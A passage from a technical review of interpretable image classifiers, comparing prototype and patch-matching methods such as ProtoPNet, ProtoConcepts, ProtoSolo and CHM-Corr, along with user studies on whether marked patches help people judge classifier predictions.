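| ProtoTree | 63.64% | 89.56% | 51.93% | 34.97% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65% | 65.50% | 64.47% | 40.41% |
| ProtoPool | 47.41% | 61.11% | 48.25% | 31.71% |
| SPARROW | 38.69% | 51.79% | 43.89% | 36.74% |
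| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04% | 60.26% | 46.12% | 35.03% |
| ACE | 37.64% | 53.25% | 22.63% | 30.56% |

Workers preferred TesNet's prototypes in 73.26% of comparisons with the other methods. This preference is relative, so a method with poor prototypes could achieve the same score if its rivals' prototypes were worse. The score also does not show that people understood the prototypes.

The 95.18% is better evidence that TesNet's prototypes mark sensible parts, but it doesn't show that workers understood the prototypes either. Workers were told to imagine someone pointing at the region and saying "this is an image of a bird" because of that part. A person can agree that a wing is a good reason to call something a bird without knowing whether TesNet responds to the wing's stripes, colour or outline.

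The last column is more worrying for patch explanations. For every method, people found fewer than half of the matches similar, even though Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most for each classification. A viewer who recognises a prototype as a wing may still not see why the model matched it with a particular part of the input.

These acceptance rates depend somewhat on which method a match is compared with. Workers always saw two pairs side by side, and they accepted 53.21% of TesNet's matches when the other pair came from ProtoTree but only 31.31% when it came from SPARROW. Some of this difference could be chance, but the rates probably don't measure similarity alone.

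A match can look poor to a person and still help the classifier. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a classifier only needs an input to be closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, even if it isn't very close. They trained a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each group of animals, and it reached about 88% accuracy even though the matched regions looked little like the prototypes.

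### Whether viewers can tell when the label is wrong

People might use an explanation to judge a label even if they can't identify every shared property. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 online participants per study, hiding the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

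| Result on bird photographs | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct choice from four species | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whether the explanations came from ProtoPNet or ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people who see a list of resemblances tend to look for reasons to accept them. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, because participants believed correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was only three points with ProtoTree.

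The contrast was similar in the four-way choice. Participants using ProtoPNet did more than twice as well as guessing but still picked the wrong species almost half the time. Participants using ProtoTree did only slightly better than guessing.

The difficulty with ProtoTree seems to lie in deciding whether a prototype is present in the photograph. Unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain ProtoTree's result, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly. Kim and colleagues also ran a version in which people picked the first step of ProtoTree's reasoning that they disagreed with. These participants judged 52.8% of the predictions correctly, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

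On the same four-way choice, participants shown GradCAM's heat maps scored 71.2%. This is a warning for patch methods, because an explanation with no training images did better than they did. But GradCAM explained a different network to different participants. When the model's prediction was wrong, GradCAM's participants scored 26.4%, about the level of guessing. The study has no equivalent result for ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

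Davoodi and colleagues criticise the study for hiding ProtoPNet's similarity scores and for sorting the prototypes by class, which doesn't follow the model's procedure. Hiding the scores made the third task harder, because participants couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one. Showing them might have improved the results, although the scores would have been a doubtful guide to what looked similar.

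### Adding up ten matches

Davoodi and colleagues tested that third task with the scores included. For each photograph, they showed participants the ten highest-scoring prototypes in order. Each prototype was labeled with its class number and with a confidence relative to the top match, which counted as 100%. Participants then guessed which class the model had predicted.

| Method | Predictions guessed correctly |
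|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.01% |
| TesNet | 92.86% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 85.40% |
| ProtoPool | 48.77% |

These results don't necessarily contradict the difficulties that Kim and colleagues found, because a participant could do well here without looking at the birds. If the number 12 appears beside six of the ten prototypes, including the first, then class 12 is a good guess. The experiment therefore shows that people can easily combine the items when each prototype belongs to one class, but not that they understand the matches. Workers accepted only 40.41% of ProtoPNet's matches as similar, yet they could predict its label 96% of the time.

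The experiment also left out the hardest cases. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the model gave the same label using the ten prototypes alone as it did using the full set. For ProtoPool on CUB, ten prototypes reproduced 12% of the model's decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%.

Another cause of ProtoPool's result is that its classes share prototypes, so each item in the explanation came with three class numbers instead of one. Sharing reduces the number of prototypes a viewer has to learn for the whole model, but it makes each decision harder to add up. The total number of prototypes is therefore a poor measure of how hard a model's explanations are to follow.

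### Showing several patches for one prototype

Since identifying the property seems to be the hardest task for patch explanations, one solution is to show more examples of the same prototype. Ma and colleagues do this with ProtoConcepts, a modification that works with ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool. It represents each prototype as a ball in latent space instead of a single point, and the explanation shows the training patches that fall inside the ball.

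For ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, the similarity score becomes

s = min[log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), log((r + 1)/(r + ε))],

where d is the distance from a cell to the ball's centre and r sets the size of the ball. The score rises as a cell approaches the ball and then stays constant inside it. With r = 0.31, for example, cells at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.001 both score 1.44, whereas ProtoPNet would give them 3.93 and 6.91.

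One loss term keeps the balls small, and another pulls patches from each training image towards several prototypes of its class, so that most balls contain more than one patch. The method skips projection and, after training, removes any prototype whose ball is empty.

Seeing several patches for a prototype can correct a viewer's mistaken guess about which property it represents. In one example, ProtoPNet explains its classification of a male ruby-throated hummingbird with a patch that shows a red throat, so a viewer would probably conclude that red mattered. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype includes some patches with red throats and others with grey ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that this prototype represents the grey head and the transition to a white breast.

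Looking for a common feature is more reliable here than with whole-image neighbours, because all the patches in a ball are close to the same centre. Two patches can still lie on opposite sides of the centre and share little. The display also loses some case fidelity, because the network compares the input with the centre of the ball, which need not be the vector of any real patch. The patches show what kind of input gets the full score, but they are not the stored examples.

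The change costs little accuracy. The table shows results on cropped CUB photographs.

| Method | Network | One patch | Several patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | VGG-19 | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 80.7% | 79.8% |
| ProtoPool | DenseNet-161 | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 85.2% |

The size of the ball matters more. With a small starting radius, only 61 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes contained any training patches, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy to 81.5%. Every prototype contained patches when the radius was large, but Ma and colleagues warn that patches in an oversized ball may have little in common.

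They also ran a user study with ten test photographs. Participants saw the strongest matches for the model's top two species and chose which species they thought it had predicted. Those shown ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those shown ordinary ProtoPNet explanations. Random guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it is about one more correct answer in ten. The study didn't ask participants which property they thought the patches shared, so it is only indirect evidence that several patches make the property clearer.

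Another approach is to separate the properties inside the model. Elhadri and colleagues discuss LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape and texture. The viewer can then see how much colour contributed to a match, but not how much shape and texture each contributed.

### Letting users split a prototype

Showing several patches may reveal that they have nothing obvious in common. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) give examples from PIP-Net in which a single prototype includes both heads and wings. Their method, YoursProtoP, lets a user split such a prototype in two.

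The program first looks for prototypes whose top patches form at least two groups, each with similar vectors. The user sees the patches and labels each one "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something else". The program then copies the prototype's class weights and the part of the network that detects the prototype. It trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, it briefly retrains the class weights of the two new prototypes.

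On CUB, splitting ten prototypes left accuracy at 84.3%. The purity of those prototypes, the share of their patches that show the same body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90. The program chose these splits without any labels from users. On a synthetic bird dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased, so the result for ten prototypes may not hold when many more are split.

Michalski and colleagues then asked 54 people, 18 for each dataset, to split prototypes themselves. Each person considered the ten prototypes that the program had ranked as most mixed.

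| Dataset | Called inconsistent before splitting | Called more consistent afterwards | Agreement between users | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

Most participants thought their splits had worked. But they were judging the result of their own labels, and the study had no comparison group that saw random splits. It also didn't test whether the new prototypes helped anyone understand or predict the model's decisions.

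The method moves some of the work of interpretation to an earlier stage. On birds, splitting ten prototypes took about six minutes and 120 decisions. PIP-Net uses 495 prototypes for CUB, so checking all of them at that pace would take about five hours, although consistent ones would presumably be quicker. This work could be worthwhile for someone who uses the same model every day, but it makes little sense for someone who sees a single explanation.

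The low agreement on cats and dogs is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse another person's splits. Michalski and colleagues think some of these prototypes contained more than two concepts, so users had to choose which two to separate. Different users would then get different prototypes, and could get different explanations for the same photograph.

### Deciding from one prototype

*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) addresses the third task. Like ProtoPNet, it has ten prototypes per class, but only the best match counts towards the class's total. The total is almost exactly that match's score multiplied by a weight, so the viewer has nothing to add up. In one example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross scores 4.99 against a prototype of that species, for a total of 15.89. The photograph's best match among the western gull prototypes scores 1.92, for a total of 5.11.

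Peng and colleagues measure "cognitive complexity" by the number of prototypes needed to explain one class. ProtoSolo needs one and ProtoPNet needs ten. But the label also depends on the best match from every other class, so a viewer who wants to know why a bird wasn't labeled a gull needs to see at least one more match.

| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, all ten prototypes count | 79.2% | 86.1% |
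| ProtoPNet, only the best of ten counts | 72.4% | 87.4% |
| ProtoSolo | 74.9% | 89.5% |

On birds, using only the best match reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy by almost seven points, and ProtoSolo recovered about a third of that loss. On cars, ProtoSolo was more accurate than the ordinary ProtoPNet. A single distinctive feature may be enough to identify many car models, while similar bird species more often require several.

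ProtoPNet compares all the measurements in one cell of the feature map. ProtoSolo recovers accuracy by instead comparing one measurement's values across all 49 cells. These values form a map of where that feature is strong, so each prototype covers the entire image, like a whole-image prototype. The explanation still draws a box around the strongest area, as it would for a patch prototype.

This comparison makes the shared property harder to identify. The input has 64 such maps, and ProtoSolo uses the one closest to the prototype, which may not measure the same feature as the prototype. For example, if a training bird's beak and the new bird's eye both produced strong responses in the upper left of their photographs, the two maps could match even though the features differ. Training may make such matches rare, but the scoring formula allows them.

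When one of ten matches makes no sense, a viewer can discount it and look at the rest, as Davoodi and colleagues recommend. A viewer who gets only one match can't do this. Peng and colleagues did not run a user study, so the only evidence that ProtoSolo's explanations are easier to understand is the number of prototypes each one uses.

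## Direct comparisons of whole images with and without marked patches

The user studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree had no group that saw whole training photographs, so they can't show whether marked patches help people more than whole images do. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2022 by showing people neighbouring training images with and without boxes. Kenny and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with post-hoc explanations.

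### Re-ranking neighbours by five patch pairs

Besides the nearest-neighbour vote on pooled features, Nguyen and colleagues built two patch-matching classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Both use the pooled comparison only to find the 50 nearest training images. They then reorder these 50 by patch similarity and predict the most common class among the top 20.

Both classifiers also weight each of the input's 49 cells according to its similarity to the training image's pooled vector, so the pooled average still influences which patches count.

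EMD-Corr is named after the earth mover's distance, the lowest cost of reshaping one pile of earth into another. Here the piles are the importance weights of the two images' cells, and the cost of moving weight from cell i to cell j is the cosine distance d_ij between their vectors. The method looks for the amounts f_ij that minimise

Σ_i Σ_j d_ij f_ij.

Suppose the input has a weight of 0.7 on a bird's head and 0.3 on the sky, while a training image has 0.5 on a head and 0.5 on a twig. The distances are 0.1 from head to head, 0.9 from head to twig, 0.8 from sky to head and 0.6 from sky to twig. Multiplying each weight moved by its distance gives the lowest total when 0.5 moves from head to head, 0.2 from head to twig and 0.3 from sky to twig. That total is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.41. With 49 cells in each image, EMD-Corr adds up these products for only the five largest flows.

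CHM-Corr first matches patches using a separate network trained to locate corresponding points in two photographs. For each cell of the input, this network picks one cell of the training image. CHM-Corr then discards the input cells with low importance and adds up the five highest cosine similarities among the remaining pairs.

The explanation shows up to five training images from the predicted class, with the five matched patches marked in each. In preliminary tests, nine or more pairs of matched patches per image made the display too dense to read, and three pairs gave people too little information.

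These displays have better score fidelity than most patch explanations in one respect, because a photograph's place in the new ranking depends only on the five pairs marked on it. But the boxes don't explain how the 50 images were shortlisted, and if none of those images belongs to the right species, patch matching can't recover that species. The boxes also rely on the usual assumption that a cell describes the pixels underneath it.

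### What patch matching does to accuracy

The table compares the patch methods with an ordinary ResNet-50 and the whole-image vote. In the Adversarial Patch set, each ImageNet photograph has a small round sticker designed to make ResNet-50 classify the image as a toaster. ImageNet-R contains mostly artworks of ImageNet objects.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Whole-image vote | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
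|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.77% | 74.93% | 74.40% |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04% | 59.30% | 59.43% | 59.86% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17% | 36.18% | 37.75% | 37.62% |
| ImageNet sketches | 24.09% | 24.72% | 25.36% | 25.61% |
| CUB, general features | not run | 54.72% | 60.29% | 53.65% |
| CUB, wildlife features | 85.83% | 85.46% | 84.98% | 83.27% |

On the photographs with stickers, the whole-image vote alone beats ResNet-50 by 4.26 points, and CHM-Corr, which adds patch matching, beats it by 4.82. Patch matching matters more on artworks, where the vote alone gains almost nothing over ResNet-50 and the patch methods gain about 1.5 points.

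On CUB, EMD-Corr is 5.57 points more accurate than the whole-image vote with features trained on ImageNet, but it has no advantage with features from a network trained on wildlife. Presumably the wildlife features separate bird species so well that even their average keeps most of the useful information. CHM-Corr was less accurate than the whole-image vote with both sets of features.

EMD-Corr also depends heavily on its importance weights. When every cell had the same weight, its accuracy fell to 53.47% with the general features and 79.72% with the wildlife features. Limiting the comparison to five pairs had little effect. With all 2,401 pairs, accuracy was 59.44% with the general features and 85.42% with the wildlife features.

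To test whether people could choose better patches, Nguyen and colleagues also built a variant of CHM-Corr that replaced the automatically chosen patches with up to five containing annotated body parts, such as the beak, tail and right wing. Accuracy on CUB fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%, and using 10 or 15 body parts raised it only to about 82.3%. The automatic patches sometimes include background, so the patches that help the classifier most are not necessarily the ones a person would use to identify the bird.

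Matching patches takes much longer than the whole-image vote. For 1,000 bird photographs, an efficient version of the vote took about ten seconds, while the re-ranking step took 32 minutes in EMD-Corr and almost two hours in CHM-Corr.

### Whether the boxes helped people

Nguyen and colleagues tested six displays on ImageNet and CUB, with about 60 online participants per display and dataset. In each of 30 questions, participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and confidence, and usually an explanation, then judged whether the label was right. Half of the sampled predictions were wrong, so a participant who accepted every label would score about 50%.

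Two of the displays showed the same re-ranked neighbours as EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr but hid the boxes. The no-explanation group judged an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Display | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Whole neighbours from the pooled vote | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes visible | 78.87% | 67.64% |
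| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes visible | 77.23% | 69.72% |

On CUB, both groups with visible boxes did significantly better than the other four groups. The CHM-Corr group scored 4.97 percentage points higher than the group shown whole neighbours from the pooled vote, or about 1.5 more correct answers out of 30.

On ImageNet, the group without an explanation did best. Most people can recognise a tow truck without help, and seeing similar photographs may lead them to abandon a correct judgment. When classifiers labelled a tow truck "cab", everyone without an explanation rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's neighbours, with or without boxes, accepted it.

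The name "no explanation" is slightly misleading for this group, because before each question participants saw training photographs of the predicted class, three for ImageNet and six for CUB, to show what the label meant. The comparison is therefore between general examples of a class and neighbours chosen for their resemblance to the input. On CUB, adding the neighbours from the pooled vote to the general examples did not improve accuracy.

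Each classifier's users judged a different set of photographs and decisions, which is the main confound. ResNet-50's mistakes on ImageNet may have been easier to spot than those of the nearest-neighbour vote. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that an earlier study with a single classifier found post-hoc neighbours more useful than no explanation. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence that showing neighbours harms people's judgment.

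### Separating the boxes from the photographs

The hidden-box displays reduce this problem because they keep the classifier the same, so the groups no longer differ in how it makes mistakes. Participants may still have judged different samples of its decisions.

On CUB, showing the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 points for CHM-Corr. The re-ranked neighbours without boxes changed accuracy by −0.6 and 1.0 points compared with the whole neighbours from the pooled vote, so the boxes seem to account for most of the benefit. On ImageNet, the boxes changed accuracy by 1.2 and −0.3 points, and neither difference was significant.

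The overall figures for CUB don't show a large shift that occurred in how people judged correct and wrong predictions. Half of the predictions were wrong, so a group with an overall accuracy of A percent that accepted r percent of the labels had an accuracy of A + r − 50 on correct predictions and A − r + 50 on wrong ones. The table combines the figures that Nguyen and colleagues report with values from these formulas.

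| Display on CUB | Right about correct predictions | Right about wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Whole neighbours from the pooled vote | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 92.9% | 35.4% |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, boxes visible | 84.9% | 50.3% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 38.8% |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, boxes visible | 86.0% | 53.5% |

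People caught 33.22% of the wrong predictions when shown whole neighbours from the pooled vote and 53.45% when shown CHM-Corr's marked patches, but their accuracy on correct predictions was about ten points lower with the patches. Adding only the boxes raised the share of errors caught by about 15 points for both patch methods and lowered accuracy on correct predictions by seven or eight points.

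So the boxes made people more doubtful of the predictions in general, as well as better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. More doubt alone would have raised accuracy on wrong predictions as much as it lowered accuracy on correct ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Only the gain of about four points in overall accuracy is evidence that people judged the predictions better.

The gain also depends on the study's unusually high share of wrong predictions. People would judge more predictions correctly with CHM-Corr's marked patches than with whole neighbours from the pooled vote only if more than about a third of predictions were wrong. The classifiers' actual error rates on CUB were 14.5% for the vote and 16.7% for CHM-Corr. If people responded in the same way at those rates, they would be right about 87% of the time with whole neighbours and 81% with marked patches. Accepting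 every CHM-Corr label would be right 83% of the time, which is better than judging them with the marked patches.

These estimates are rough because people would probably become more trusting if they saw fewer mistakes. Missing an error and rejecting a correct label may also not be equally harmful. With 15% of predictions wrong, marked patches would still be the better choice if missing an error were about three times as harmful.

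### Why people rejected more labels

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why marked patches make people more sceptical. One is that patch matching retrieves more varied photographs, which give people more evidence against a wrong label. They measured more variety in the patch methods' neighbours, but only for photographs that everyone got wrong when shown whole neighbours and everyone got right when shown CHM-Corr explanations.

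The hidden-box results suggest that variety is a minor cause. People who saw the re-ranked photographs without boxes caught only two to six points more errors than people who saw the neighbours from the pooled vote. Most of the increase came when the boxes were visible.

The other suggestion is that people lose confidence when a box falls on background or on an uninformative part of the bird. This fits the results better, and would also explain why people rejected correct labels more often, since explanations of correct labels can contain such boxes too. But participants weren't asked why they rejected a label. They may have noticed a real difference between two matched wings, or distrusted the classifier because a box fell on a branch.

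The benefit of marked patches also largely disappeared when the classifier kept the decisions it was confident about and people judged only the harder cases. On CUB, the combined accuracy was 87.45% for ResNet-50 without explanations, 86.66% for the whole-image vote, 86.86% for EMD-Corr and 86.25% for CHM-Corr.

### Adding boxes after the decision

Kenny and colleagues developed a way to add matched patches to the explanation of an existing classifier. It combines their twin-system approach with a search for similar cells:

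1. The twin retrieves 50 training images near the input.
2. A class activation map scores each cell by multiplying its numbers by the predicted class's weights and adding up the results. The highest-scoring cell becomes the box on the input.
3. The program searches the cells of the 50 neighbours for the vector closest to that cell's vector. It considers only cells that score more than a fifth of the highest score in their own image.
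4. It draws the second box around the winning cell in the training image.

The restriction in the third step prevents the method from pairing an important part of the input with a patch that contributes little to the class in the training image.

In networks such as ResNet-50, which average their cells before a linear final layer, the map gives each cell's exact contribution to the class score, apart from scaling and a constant. The first box therefore marks the cell that contributed most, but the network did not use the match to the training patch in its decision.

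A second version also works with networks that don't produce a feature map. It divides an image into connected regions of similar pixels, called superpixels, then enlarges each region and passes it through the network separately. When searching ten neighbours, the version with cells takes about two seconds per explanation and the superpixel version takes about 60.

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the regions marked in training images matter for classification. They covered those regions in the training data, trained the network further and measured how much its accuracy dropped on ordinary test images. For comparison, they covered random regions.

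Covering all the superpixels that counted in favour of the class reduced accuracy to 45.86% on CUB and 65.68% on ImageNet. Covering random regions reduced it to 61.55% and 68.41%. The marked regions therefore mattered more to the network's accuracy than random ones, although the difference on ImageNet was small even with about two thirds of each image covered. In a direct comparison, class activation maps found the important regions better than superpixels did.

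This is good evidence that the maps find useful regions, but it doesn't establish that a particular box shows where the network learned a feature. The test covered large areas of many photographs, whereas an explanation marks one small patch in one photograph. Kenny and colleagues also advise some caution about the results because further training changes the network.

### The study with 163 people

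For their user study, Kenny and colleagues chose 24 ImageNet photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, all involving familiar classes such as snails and lemons. Participants saw each photograph with a training image and rated their agreement that the label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Another eight photographs had correct labels and served as attention checks.

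The researchers split the 24 mislabelled photographs into sets A and B. One group of 82 people saw set A without boxes and set B with a matched pair of boxes, and the other 81 people saw the reverse. Each photograph appeared both with and without boxes, which allows a direct test of the boxes' effect.

The first significant result compares two sets of photographs that were both shown with boxes, not displays with and without boxes. Photographs in set B had an average rating of 1.93, and those in set A had 1.77 (p = 0.03). This difference could mean that the labels in set B were more plausible. Kenny and colleagues note that set B had higher ratings in general.

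Kenny and colleagues then looked for photographs whose wrong labels people had rated as fairly plausible, and found three in set A and four in set B. The four in set B had an average rating of 2.83 without boxes and 3.04 with them. This comparison does isolate the effect of the boxes, but it is weak evidence because the subgroup contains only four photographs and was chosen after the ratings were known. The p-value of 0.036 also comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07.

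Kenny and colleagues show the example of a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier labelled "lemon". A box around the lemon makes the label seem more reasonable, because it shows which object the classifier may have responded to. They call this appropriate calibration, which seems fair for the pie, since the photograph does contain lemons. But the classifier's labels for all 24 photographs officially counted as wrong, so the study can't show whether boxes help people tell right labels from wrong ones.

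### Whether the two studies agree

The studies appear to conflict. Boxes made people more willing to reject wrong labels in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, but slightly more willing to accept some wrong labels in the study by Kenny and colleagues.

However, Nguyen and colleagues found the larger effect with bird species, and Kenny and colleagues tested people only on ImageNet. Neither study found a substantial overall effect of boxes on ImageNet, so their results agree fairly well where they overlap.

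Boxes may work differently on the two kinds of photograph because they can serve different purposes. A photograph of a single bird has one correct species, so a box can draw attention to a marking that doesn't match. When a photograph has several reasonable labels, such as one of a pie with lemons on top, a box can show which object the label refers to. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by using a revised set of ImageNet labels that corrects many misleading ones.

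The displays also differed. CHM-Corr shows up to 25 patch pairs that determined the ranking of the neighbours, while the post-hoc display shows one pair that had no role in the decision. Even if the two studies had used the same photographs, a difference in their results could have come from the number of pairs shown rather than from whether the method computed them before or after the decision.

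### Showing photographs from several classes

Changing which whole images people see, without marking patches, can also make them notice errors. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the nearest neighbour from each of the five most probable classes, instead of five neighbours from the predicted class. If a classifier labels a bird "Caspian tern", the viewer also sees similar birds of four other species.

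They tested this on CUB with 60 lay users. Both groups judged the same classifier, which avoids one confound of the 2022 study.

| Five whole photographs from | Users | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class | 33 | 54.55% | 90.99% | 22.28% |
| The five most probable classes | 27 | 64.58% | 79.78% | 49.31% |

Showing several classes, without boxes, raised the share of errors that people caught from 22.28% to 49.31%. People again did worse on correct predictions, this time by about 11 points. Both displays use whole photographs, so the poor results for whole images in the 2022 study may be due as much to showing only the predicted class as to leaving out the boxes. A test that included both several classes and boxes could show whether boxes still help once people have seen the alternatives.

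*PCNN* also uses the photographs in the classification. A second network, the comparator, estimates whether the input and a neighbour belong to the same class. For each of the classifier's ten most probable classes, the system multiplies the classifier's probability by the comparator's score for the nearest image of that class. On CUB, this raised accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. EMD-Corr reached 84.98% and CHM-Corr reached 83.27%.

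Although the explanation shows whole photographs, the comparator receives all the cells of both images and can relate cells in one to cells in the other, so its advantage is not evidence that pooled comparison works better. That advantage comes largely from training on difficult pairs of similar species. When Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked the probable classes without the classifier's own probabilities, the trained comparator reached 87.72%, compared with 60.20% for untrained cosine similarity between pooled vectors and 54.83% for an untrained patch comparison.

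The choice of images also mattered in a study by Ford and Keane (2025), *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. They asked 98 people to judge a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script meant to be unfamiliar to them. Everyone saw three whole training images per prediction. One group saw a twin-system's nearest neighbours, and the other saw typical examples of the predicted class.

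Ford and Keane choose the typical examples by first making an average-looking digit from the median value of each pixel across a class. They then identify regions that matter for classifying that digit and select training images that are close to it in those regions. They don't mark the regions for the viewer.

On a five-point scale of correctness, people rated wrong predictions 2.83 on average when shown nearest neighbours and 2.49 when shown typical examples. Their ratings of correct predictions were almost the same, at 4.35 and 4.33. Unlike boxes or photographs from several classes, typical examples therefore made errors easier to notice without making people doubt correct labels.

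A likely reason is that the nearest neighbours of a misclassified digit are often unusual members of the wrong class that resemble it, while typical examples make the mismatch obvious. But typical examples explain less about the individual decision. The formula that ranks the images depends on the input only through its predicted class, so two very different digits with the same predicted class could get the same three examples.

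### Later tests of marked patches

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...*, studied CHM-Corr again with 18 machine-learning experts. In some tasks, the experts saw the usual fixed explanation. In others, they could choose which patches of the bird CHM-Corr compared and see whether its label changed. In one example, CHM-Corr labelled a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only patches of the body, but gave the correct label when a user added the beak.

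| Explanation | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches | 72.68% | 85.21% | 60.13% |
| Patches chosen by the user | 73.57% | 86.79% | 59.39% |

Letting people choose the patches made no significant difference, and it could even mislead them. When the classifier's original label was wrong, people rejected it 65.43% of the time if their choice of patches led the classifier to the right species, but only 52.55% of the time if the label stayed the same after their changes.

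The results for fixed patches are close to those of the lay users in 2022, who were right about 85.99% of correct predictions and 53.45% of wrong ones. This suggests that the earlier figures for marked patches were not due to chance. But the 2024 study had no group with whole images or hidden boxes, so it didn't test the earlier finding that the boxes themselves helped.

An independent study, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), had less encouraging results. It compared explanations that highlight important features, explanations that show examples, and explanations that do both. The 274 participants made a decision alone before receiving the AI's advice, which lets researchers distinguish people who followed wrong advice from people who would have made the same mistake anyway.

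None of the three styles improved people's reliance on the AI compared with advice alone. The two styles with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. Adding highlighted features to examples therefore did not remove the risk that people accept a mistake because the images look alike. But highlighting features differs from pairing patches between two photographs, so the study doesn't directly contradict the benefit of boxes on bird images.
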